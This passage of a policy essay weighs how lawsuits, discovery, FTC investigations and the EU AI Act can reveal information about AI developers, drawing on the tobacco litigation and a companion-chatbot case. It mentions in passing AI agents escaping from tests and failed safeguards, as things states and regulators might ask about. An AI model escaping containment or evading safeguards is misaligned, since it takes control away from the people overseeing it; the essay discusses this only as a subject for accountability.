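On balance, OpenAI's argument is convincing for models that mainly help with ordinary work. But if a model can break into well-protected systems, giving it to defenders first seems better than releasing it to everyone or keeping it completely secret.

### What lawsuits can reveal without any delay

A lawsuit can improve preparedness even if it never slows a developer. During discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant documents, plaintiffs can question a company's staff under oath and obtain records the company would not publish.

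The tobacco litigation of the 1990s is the best precedent. Minnesota sued the main cigarette makers in 1994 and settled in 1998. Cigarette sales never stopped, but before the settlement the lawsuit forced the companies to produce tens of millions of pages of internal documents. Researchers and regulators used the documents for decades as evidence of what the companies had known about addiction and disease.

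Lawsuits have already made some information about AI developers public. In the Musk case, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified in 2025 about a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that he wrote for the board. Such evidence helps outsiders judge whether a company's directors can control its managers, but it reveals little about what the next model can do. The states and nonprofits could ask more useful questions, such as how often agents escaped from tests and who decided to resume training.

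Timing is also a problem, because Minnesota needed almost four years, and a document about a 2026 model may have little practical use in 2030. An injunction hearing could produce sworn evidence much sooner, so Florida might learn a lot from its motion even if the judge refuses to stop OpenAI from developing models.

Lawsuits can also lead to legislation. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over her son's death, and she later supported a California bill on companion chatbots. The governor signed it a year after she sued. The law requires companies, including those that nobody has sued, to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Garcia's case gave legislators a specific harm to address, though it was not the only reason for the law.

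Regulators can demand information without filing a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the new federal task force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. The commission generally has to keep what it collects confidential, so officials may become better prepared without the public learning what they found.

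The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers without proving that anyone has suffered harm, which makes them much better suited than a lawsuit to finding out about a new risk. But it may withhold many of the answers from the public to protect trade secrets and security.

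Litigation can also make information harder to get. Judges often approve protective orders that keep commercial documents secret, and companies can settle before a trial makes them public. Lawyers may also direct an internal investigation so that its findings are privileged and the company need not hand them over. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that after data breaches, lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong and how to fix it, so the breached companies and others learned less from the attacks.

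AI developers have similar reasons to stay quiet. An engineer who writes "this agent could escape again" may prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff could read the sentence to a jury. American evidence rules help a little, because a plaintiff generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. An honest memo written before the accident does not get the same protection.

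Legislators could bar plaintiffs in private lawsuits from using reports that companies promptly make to a regulator, while leaving the companies liable for the harm itself. Plaintiffs could also make public disclosure a condition of settling. The 1998 tobacco settlement required the companies to keep their documents available to the public, and the states suing OpenAI could ask for regular public reports on escaped agents and failed safeguards. OpenAI would probably resist this much less than a ban on new models.
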